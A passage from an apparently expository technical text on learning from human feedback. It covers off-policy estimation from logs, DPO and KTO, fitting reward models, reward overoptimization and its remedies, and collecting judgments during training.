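where $\pi_{\mathrm{log}}$ is the policy that produced the log and $R_i$ is the rating of response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$.

A new policy might give B 80% of the time. Each logged A then gets a weight of $0.2/0.9=0.22$, and each B gets $0.8/0.1=8$. The 45 approved As contribute $45\times0.22/100=0.10$ to the estimate and the 8 approved Bs contribute $8\times8/100=0.64$, for a total of 0.74. This matches the new policy's true approval rate, and the developers have found it without showing anyone its responses. Training that maximizes the estimate produces a policy that gives B every time.

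The estimate is imprecise because ten ratings supply 0.64 of the 0.74. If one user who approved of B had disapproved instead, the estimate would have been 0.66, while changing one rating of an A would move it by only 0.002. The number of Bs in the log also varies by chance. With that variation included, the standard error of the estimate is 0.21, compared with 0.04 if 100 users rated the new policy directly. The old log would need about 2,400 ratings to be as precise as those 100 new ones.

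By chance, a log can even produce an estimated approval rate above 1, which is impossible. If users approved 12 of 14 Bs and 43 of 86 As, the estimate is 1.06. Dividing by the sum of the weights (131) instead of the number of responses (100) lowers it to 0.81. This correction adds a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

Long responses make the weights much more extreme, because the ratios for the individual tokens multiply. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

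The method also requires the correct logging probabilities, but many logs contain only text and ratings. Suppose the developers believe the old policy gave B 20% of the time, when it actually gave B 10% of the time. Each B then gets half the weight it should, and the estimate falls from 0.74 to 0.43.

Weighting the logged ratings cannot show how good a response is if the old policy never gave it. If the new policy sometimes gives a response C that is not in the log, the basic formula counts C as worth zero, without any evidence. The version that divides by the sum of the weights effectively assumes, also without evidence, that C is as good as the new policy's other responses.

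Commercial systems often show only the response they consider most likely, as eBay's did. The logging probability is then 1 for that response and 0 for every other, so these probabilities can't be used for correction. This leaves the average of each rating times the new policy's probability of giving that response. Training on this average teaches the policy to copy bad responses as well as good ones, because making any response with a positive rating more likely raises the average. For example, if two responses to different prompts have ratings of 1 and 0.2, and the policy gives each with probability 0.5, the average is 0.3. Raising both probabilities to 1 doubles it to 0.6.

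Dividing by the sum of the probabilities fixes this. The result is 0.6 both before and after the change, so copying every response doesn't increase it. If the policy gives the good response with probability 1 and the bad one with probability 0.1, the result rises to 0.93.

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, tested these ideas on a program that turns English questions about a map into database queries. They trained the starting model on 2,000 questions with correct queries, then had it write queries for 1,000 new questions. Nine people judged the 995 valid queries. Each query got only one judgment, as in most real logs.

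Few people can read a database query, so the interface broke each one into simple statements about things such as the town and the kind of place it would search for. People marked each statement right or wrong, which took 16 seconds per query on average. The policy could therefore learn from the correct parts of a query even if it contained a mistake. Lawrence and Riezler also made a simulated log of 22,765 questions, for which a program compared each query with the correct one. The table shows the gains over the starting model in F1, a 100-point measure of how many answers were correct.

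| Method | Human judgments | Simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating only fully correct queries | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| Weighting whole queries | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| Same, divided by the sum of probabilities | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Weighting each part of a query | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Same, divided by the sum of probabilities | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The last method was the only one that significantly beat filtering on the human judgments. Judging the parts separately helped on both logs. Dividing by the sum of probabilities improved whole-query weighting only on the simulated log. Gains on that log were much larger overall, but it was 23 times as big and its judge never made mistakes, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and noise.

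### When the policy moves beyond the log

In a conversation, a reply can affect how the other person feels several turns later. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried to learn such effects from 14,232 stored exchanges between people and a varied collection of chatbots. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried the same with 46,061 exchanges in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. Users could vote replies up or down, and the teams also calculated rewards from features of the text, such as how positive the user's next message was.

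Both projects used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from choosing a word $a$ after the conversation so far, $s$. Training moves each estimate toward

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the conversation with the new word added, and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. The maximum is over a vocabulary of 20,000 words, most of which never appear at that point in the log, so their values are guesses. Suppose all the true values are 0 and the guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 20,000 guesses will then be about 4. The formula passes that error back to the previous word, and from there to the one before it.

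A chatbot learning from live conversations would try a word it had overrated, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate of that word. With a fixed log, nothing corrects the mistake. One policy trained this way asked a question in every turn because questions earned a reward, and it produced sentences like "where did you say to me?".

The teams' main remedy was a KL penalty for moving away from an ordinary language model. They also calculated each estimate of future reward several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest result. In the 2020 project, 80 people talked to the finished chatbots and rated them on five 7-point scales. The average totals were 8.7 for plain Q-learning, 12.2 for the better of two versions with the penalty, and 16.0 for the language model the team started from. The penalty therefore recovered about half of what Q-learning had lost.

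The policies with the penalty got more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the original model, so training partly succeeded in increasing what it rewarded. They also repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small and that the policies settled on a narrow range of its high-reward conversations.

The votes were of limited use because people rarely voted, even when asked to. In the 2019 project, a policy trained on votes scored a total of 13.0, and one trained on users' sentiment scored 15.4. Jaques and colleagues concluded that signals in the conversation itself were a more practical source of feedback. The 2020 results don't support that conclusion very well, since the corresponding totals were 14.5 and 14.4.

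### Direct preference optimization

If the log contains comparisons, developers can train on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. DPO does this with the KL-penalized objective from the first section. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can fit a policy directly to the comparisons and still target the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a reward model.

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the policy's average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$. To find the best policy, multiply the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so that high-reward responses become more likely. These products don't add up to 1, so divide them by their sum:

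$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right)$$

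The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum covers every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

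$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the difference becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the policy gets wrong influence training more than pairs it gets right. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the policy's output degenerate.

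The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the preferred response becomes half as likely as before and the other becomes a tenth as likely, the loss still falls to 0.62. The probability they lose must shift to other responses, which may include ones that nobody has compared.

Having only one comparison per pair can also push the policy too far toward the chosen response. When several labelers disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at a particular gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and it is lowest when the policy never gives the rejected response. DPO's built-in penalty cannot prevent this, because $\beta$ changes only how quickly the loss falls. Developers can stop training early or use IPO, a variant that trains toward a fixed gap.

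Stored comparisons often involve responses from a model other than the one being trained. If that other model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the starting model to imitate the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the source of the data. They tested DPO on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, whose labelers had judged responses from a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Using a simulated rater, however, Zhang and colleagues found that a separate reward model fits preferences more closely than the reward implied by a DPO policy.

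Some recent applications of DPO use no stored judgments. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to reply to hotel reviews on TripAdvisor. They had no ratings of the hotels' replies, so they assumed that the hotel's reply was the preferred response and had GPT-4 write a worse one, based on research into how businesses should handle complaints. If a guest complained mainly about slow procedures, for instance, the worse reply had more apology and sympathy than explanation. Llama 2 scored the hotels' replies to negative reviews, and the team removed the weakest ones, leaving 1,200 reviews in the training set.

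Three evaluators compared the policy's replies to 200 negative reviews with GPT-4's. They preferred the policy's 71.8% of the time and GPT-4's 7.2% of the time. They also tended to prefer the policy's replies over the hotels' own, so the policy had improved on the examples it learned from.

Several things besides the preference pairs could explain this. Hotels' replies often contain facts missing from the review, such as that the hotel was full that week, and a model that imitates them learns to make up such facts. Wang and Ge added the missing facts to the training prompts, and the average number of invented facts per reply fell from 5.8 to 0.07. They also modified DPO to loosen its penalty and trained on the easiest pairs first. For negative reviews, an automatic measure of similarity to the hotels' replies fell from 0.21 to 0.12 without the added facts, but only to 0.17 without the preference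 pairs.

### Learning from good and bad labels

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, so there is no pair for DPO to use. KTO, the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only a good or bad label for each response. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss is

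$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\right]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is good}\\[4pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the response is bad}\end{cases}$$

As in DPO, $r_\theta(x,y)=\log\left(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)$ measures how much more likely training has made the response. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight good and bad examples respectively, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to $y$.

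The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. A good response lowers the loss only if its $r_\theta$ rises relative to $z_0$. If the policy changes so broadly that both rise together, the loss doesn't fall, so the policy has to learn what makes the good responses good. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require fresh responses, which are slow to generate. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing prompts with stored responses to other prompts, averaging the same log ratio, and replacing a negative average with zero.

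In KTO, very hard examples have little influence on the policy. Suppose $\beta(r_\theta-z_0)$ is −5 for a response labeled good. The curve is almost flat there, so the example has about 1/38 of the influence it would have at 0. In DPO, a pair that the policy gets wrong by the same amount has nearly the maximum influence. KTO's low weight on such examples helps if the label is a mistake, but if the label is right, the policy may never learn something important.

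If ratings are on a scale, the developers need to choose a cutoff and treat responses above it as good and those below it as bad. They can give extreme ratings more weight. If one kind of label is rare, they can increase its $\lambda$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5 for most tasks, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U$ at 1, this range puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

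For its experiments, the team split each comparison into two labeled examples, calling the preferred response good and the other bad. KTO was competitive with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, again with GPT-4 as the judge. It also beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the team removed up to 90% of the good examples.

Another test was closer to a real log because it kept only one response per prompt. The team trained the Mistral 7B model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, and compared the model's responses with those in the collection. KTO won 65% of comparisons when trained on all the data and 63% when trained on one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. DPO, trained on full pairs, won 60%. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so KTO's 3-point advantage over DPO could be due to chance, but removing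 most of the data lowered KTO's win rate by only 2 points.

Splitting comparisons is a crude way to get labels, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. If both responses are good, the losing response still gets a bad label. But these labels have an advantage over thumbs ratings from a product, because someone judged every response in the dataset. KTO has no rule for the many responses in a product's log that users never rated.

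## Fitting a reward model to a fixed set of judgments

A reward model fitted to stored judgments can score responses that nobody has judged, so the policy can learn from new responses after people have finished judging.

Developers collect the judgments, fit the reward model to most of them and test it on the rest. They then train the policy on the reward model's scores, usually with a KL penalty, and decide when to stop, since training for too long leads to overoptimization.

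### A reward learned from existing ratings

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm and colleagues used ratings that another team had already collected. The dataset had five summaries of each of 500 news articles, four by computer programs and one by a person. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary on a 3-point scale, and Böhm and colleagues used the average.

They fitted reward models in two ways. One minimized the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The other turned the five ratings for each article into as many as ten comparisons and used the Bradley-Terry formula. On held-out summaries, the best models of each kind had rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.49 and 0.51. The best correlation for ROUGE, a family of automatic measures that count the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one, was 0.29. But even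 with the better reward model, 44% of the summaries it picked out as good were not.

The team then trained two versions of the same summarizer, one with ROUGE as the reward and one with the learned reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles. The learned-reward version averaged 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.75 for the ROUGE version. Its summary was rated higher for 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE version's for 15%. The test was small, but it shows that an inaccurate reward model can still be useful if it is better than the alternative.

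Böhm and colleagues did this without a KL penalty. They used the reward to train only the part of the summarizer that picks sentences from the article. A separate, fixed part rephrased them. The policy therefore had far fewer ways to get a high score with a bad summary than a language model that writes freely has.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Stiennon and colleagues had far more data. They fitted reward models to between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had learned only from Reddit posts, but on news summaries it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%).

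Such figures are averages over the kinds of responses that people judged. Training favors responses that the reward model scores too highly, so an error that affects few of the held-out responses can affect most of the responses the trained policy produces.

Stiennon and colleagues found an error of this kind when they had labelers make small improvements to summaries. The reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, these rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. A policy can exploit this bias by writing longer summaries.

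*CriticHack* (2026) reports a problem that both of the usual checks missed. The researchers trained a simulated robot on scores from *Robometer* (2026), a reward model that judges videos of robots. As training went on, the robot opened the drawer it was told to open more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. When the researchers used the simulator's own signal of task completion instead, only the successes increased.

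Robometer still separated successes from failures in the accuracy test. Most of the failures in that test were obvious and scored low. Training replaced failures like these with a mix of successes and wrong-drawer failures. A developer who looked only at the reward model's accuracy and the robot's success rate would have seen nothing wrong.

Held-out accuracy is more useful for choosing between reward models. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies for three simulated robot tasks using reward models of varying accuracy. The correlation between a reward model's held-out accuracy and the resulting policy's success was 0.83. A more accurate model is therefore probably the better choice, but its accuracy doesn't show how far a policy can safely be trained on it.

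### How overoptimization develops

To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies on an earlier version of theirs with KL penalties of different strengths. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries, but more training made them worse while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

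Measuring this decline precisely would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a simulated rater, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose scores counted as the true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these comparisons and optimized responses against those models.

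They did this both with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n doesn't train anything, but it has a KL divergence too, which is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. This comes to 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true quality $R$, measured from the starting model's average, followed

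$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

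Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same ones four times made no difference. A larger policy started out better and gained less than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

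Random error in the scores explains only part of this. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Responses that score 3 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1.5 points above the mean in true quality. The score overstates their quality, but responses with higher scores are still better on average, so selecting for higher scores would never lower average quality.

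Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the policy moves away from the judged responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better among the judged responses, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They think such failures cause most of the decline.

The experiment treats the simulated rater's scores as correct by definition, so it leaves out the error that arises when real labels differ from what people want. A real policy could therefore get worse sooner than these curves suggest.

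*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct training, with GPT-4 as the judge. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the possible improvement depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula.

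Their argument treats training as a search for the best response. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of these are relevant to any one prompt. If the true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ responses is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ better than a typical one. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting model can improve by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, these limits give

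$$\text{improvement}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A small $K$ leaves some of the possible improvement unused, while a $K$ far above $\log(pM)$ risks overoptimization without raising the limit. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons justify increasing $K$ by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter simulated rater and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth was clearly much slower than $\sqrt{M}$. The pattern also held when a third of the labels were wrong. The team selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train any policies, so the result still needs testing with reinforcement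 learning and human judges.

Developers can save copies of the policy at increasing distances from the starting model and have people compare their responses. This requires some new judgments, but they are used only to choose a copy, not to train it. With 400 comparisons per copy, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50% but not from 60% to 58%. Without new judgments, developers have to set the distance limit in advance, for example based on earlier projects with a similar amount of data.

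### Learning from stored trajectories

Fresh responses are cheap for a chatbot, but a robot has to act to produce one, and it may break something or hurt someone. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoid new trials completely. They start from stored *trajectories*, which are records of the situations a robot was in and what it did. A person compares short clips from these records, and the reward model learns a reward $r(s)$ for each situation $s$ from

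$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\left(\sum_{s\in\tau_1}r(s)-\sum_{s\in\tau_2}r(s)\right)$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two clips. The person judges whole clips, so the model has to infer which moments made one better. It then scores every moment in the stored data, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the scored records. Here the behavior is fixed but the judgments are not quite, because the team picks each new pair of clips in light of the earlier answers. All the judging ends before policy training starts.

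Shin and colleagues first checked whether standard benchmarks need a reward. They replaced every reward in the stored data with zero or the average reward, then trained policies as usual. On 12 of 17 tasks, this did little or no harm by their measure. On one task, where a simulated one-legged robot hops forward, the policy scored 1,193 with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true one. When the stored behavior is already good, many offline algorithms mostly imitate it, and the reward hardly matters. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence of a learned reward's quality, as was the gain from imitating eBay's five-star titles for the quality of the star ratings.

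The other five tasks provide a better test. The table shows results for four of them, scaled so that a policy that acts at random scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, and each result for a learned reward is an average of three runs.

| Task | Zero or constant reward, whichever did better | Learned reward, random pairs | Learned reward, pairs chosen for disagreement between models |
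|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| Running robot, random data | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| Merging traffic | −73 | 110 | 89 |

On the fifth task, moving objects in a kitchen, the two learned rewards reached 80 and 105. The maze results are impressive because they took only 10 to 15 comparisons, but a maze with one goal is simple to learn, and the running robot needed many more comparisons.

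The method can also produce behavior that is not in the stored data. In one dataset, an agent moved between random points in an open area, and no clip contained a full circuit. After one of the researchers compared clips, the policy learned to circle the area counterclockwise by combining pieces of different trajectories. In another test, the stored data came from random movements of a cart with a pole attached. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the data and 111 under the learned policy.

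Six people also tried the method, and all of them taught the circling behavior. In the medium maze, the best version of the method scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 for the true reward. These results are promising, but the team tested every finished policy in simulation. With a real robot, there would be no new trials until the first full test of the policy.

### Reward models for many robot tasks

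A more recent approach is to fit one reward model to stored videos of many robots and reuse it for new tasks. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to score the result from 1 to 5, given a video and the instruction. Only part of the data had human scores, which came from people who had evaluated robots in an earlier project. The rest were successful demonstrations, which all got a 5.

A model trained mostly on successes can't learn to recognize failure, so the team made failures out of the successes. They cut videos short, or kept the video and changed the instruction so the robot appeared to have done the wrong thing. Other AI models wrote and checked these examples. Without these examples, the average error of the smaller of two reward models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points, though it stayed about the same on the videos that people had scored.

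The team then used the larger reward model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the model's data. The reward model was fixed, but the robot made new attempts throughout training, unlike in the work of Shin and colleagues. The table gives the success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
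| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model from Google | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging every attempt | 75% | 90% |

The last two rows compare old judgments with new ones on the same task. The person did better both times, but with so few attempts the differences could be due to chance. The person also gave a pass or fail instead of a score from 1 to 5.

Other teams add comparisons to the scores. Robometer learns partly from comparisons of whole trajectories, which lets it use failed attempts that have no score. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) deals with datasets in which the two kinds of judgment conflict, for instance when the video with the lower score wins the comparison. It corrects the scores to match the comparisons before fitting the model.

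Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, used 1,117 videos of real robot attempts to test 27 models that can judge robots. The best models ranked complete attempts well, but none could reliably detect when a robot had undone its own progress. RoboReward's smaller version detected 4% of these setbacks. Another model detected 52%, but 84% of the setbacks it reported were false alarms. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf, and two of nine models gave it a higher score at the end than before the accident.

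The training data probably explain much of this. In a successful demonstration, the robot nearly always gets closer to its goal as time passes, so a model can do well by learning that later is better. A common test has the same weakness because it checks whether scores rise over time in successful videos. Liang and colleagues found that simply reporting the elapsed time would earn a perfect score. They conclude that a model may be good enough to choose the best of several attempts and still be unsafe to train on, since training searches for behavior the model overrates. They also cite an experiment on a real robot in which learned rewards were too high for unsafe behavior that people rejected.

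### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is to keep the policy closer to the starting model with a stronger KL penalty. This assumes that the reward model is reliable near the starting model and that a good enough policy exists there. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. At a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not true quality. It worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *PIRA* (2025) points out that limiting the policy's distance in this way often leaves some of the model's potential unused.

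Another remedy is to fit several reward models, known as an *ensemble*, to the same judgments. The models start from different random values or are trained on different parts of the data, so their scores tend to be close for responses like those in the data and diverge for unfamiliar ones. Averaging the scores cancels some of the errors. A related method, *pessimism*, also lowers the score of any response for which the models' scores diverge.

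Suppose four reward models give an ordinary summary scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and an unusual one 0, 1, 4 and 5. The unusual summary ranks higher by average score, 2.5 to 2.0, but lower by lowest score, 0 to 1.9. A less extreme rule than taking the lowest score is to subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average, which gives 1.9 for the ordinary summary and 0.4 for the unusual one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO, using the rewards implied by several policies.

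A single reward model can also express uncertainty if it predicts a range of possible scores, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes. One way to turn the range into a reward is to assume that the true scores are somewhat worse than predicted, with a KL penalty on how much worse. If the predicted scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the result is

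$$r_{\text{pessimistic}}=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. Doubling the uncertainty quadruples the deduction.

Both theory and experiments support pessimism. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds. The proof requires adequate data coverage, because pessimism can't find good responses where there is no data. Aouad and colleagues also cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward models.

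Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake, and fitting more models to the same data would not help. If the labelers favored long summaries, every model fitted to their choices will probably favor them too, and the models' agreement will look like confidence. The same could happen with robots if every model was trained mostly on successful demonstrations.

Pessimism also has a drawback when the models do disagree. Some unfamiliar responses are better than anything in the dataset, but a pessimistic score treats them like the bad ones. Distinguishing between them requires new judgments.

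## Collecting new human judgments while the model trains

People can supply new judgments while the policy trains. If the policy starts to produce responses that the reward model overrates, people soon judge some of those responses, and their judgments help train the next version of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and most later systems use some version of it.

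### The loop

Three processes run at the same time:

- The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores from the current reward model.
- A person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behavior and picks the better clip in each pair, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
- Training refits the reward model to the answers.

No process waits for the others, so the policy keeps learning from a slightly outdated reward model while people work through the next clips.

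The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to judge a pair. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, which took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The system prioritized pairs for which its three reward models gave conflicting predictions. People saw less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest.

On the robot tasks, this was enough for policies to do nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Results on Atari varied more. With human comparisons, the policy never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a policy trained on the game's own score. A policy rarely passes other cars by chance, but people rewarded any progress toward doing so. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a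 one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, although they had no reward formula for the task.

Developers who use this loop have to decide when to ask for human judgments. Christiano and colleagues collected the first comparisons while the policy was still acting at random, so that training could start with a usable reward model. They collected a quarter of all comparisons at this stage for the robot tasks, and 500 for each Atari game. After that, they roughly halved the rate of new comparisons each time the number of training steps doubled. For Atari, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave new ones more weight.

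People do not always keep to such a schedule. One contractor labeled at irregular times, and the hopping robot's progress became irregular too. Christiano and colleagues suspect that uneven labeling also hurt some of the Atari results, because a burst of labels covers only the situations the policy encounters at that time. This problem does not arise with a fixed dataset, which is collected before training begins.

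### Asking every question at the start

To test whether asking questions throughout training matters, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with about as many comparisons but asked for all of them at the beginning. A program that knew the true reward answered instead of people. The policies did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

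The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. A policy that acts at random loses most of its points in Pong, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model fitted to those clips would give an endless rally a high score because nobody loses a point. With later comparisons, the rater would have seen such a rally next to a clip with a winning shot and chosen the winning shot.

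The program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so noise cannot explain this failure, and more careful labeling of the same clips would not have helped. But the test is an extreme case, because a policy that acts at random behaves almost nothing like a good player. A language model can usually write a passable summary before any training on human judgments, so judgments of its early responses cover more of what the trained policy will write.

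### How new ratings correct a mistake

A small example shows why ratings of new responses can be more useful than additional ratings of old ones. The starting model answers a question with reply A 80% of the time, reply B 19% of the time and reply C 1% of the time. The true ratings of A, B and C are 3, 4 and 2. People rate 100 of the model's replies, of which 80 are A, 19 are B and one is C. They rate A and B accurately, but the person who sees C gives it a 5 by mistake.

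The best policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the average rating so far. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the products are

$$0.80\,e^{6}=323,\qquad 0.19\,e^{8}=566,\qquad 0.01\,e^{10}=220$$

Dividing by their sum, 1,109, gives C a 20% share. Based on the ratings, this policy should average 3.91, but its true average is 3.31.

The next 100 ratings are of replies from the new policy, so about 20 of them are of C. If all 20 are 2s, C's average falls to $(5+20\times2)/21=2.14$, and its share of replies drops below 0.1%. If the 100 ratings were of the starting model's replies instead, only about one would be of C, and a rating of 2 would lower C's average only to 3.5.

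| Ratings used | A | B | C | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 80% | 19% | 1% | 3.18 |
| 100 from the starting model | 29% | 51% | 20% | 3.31 |
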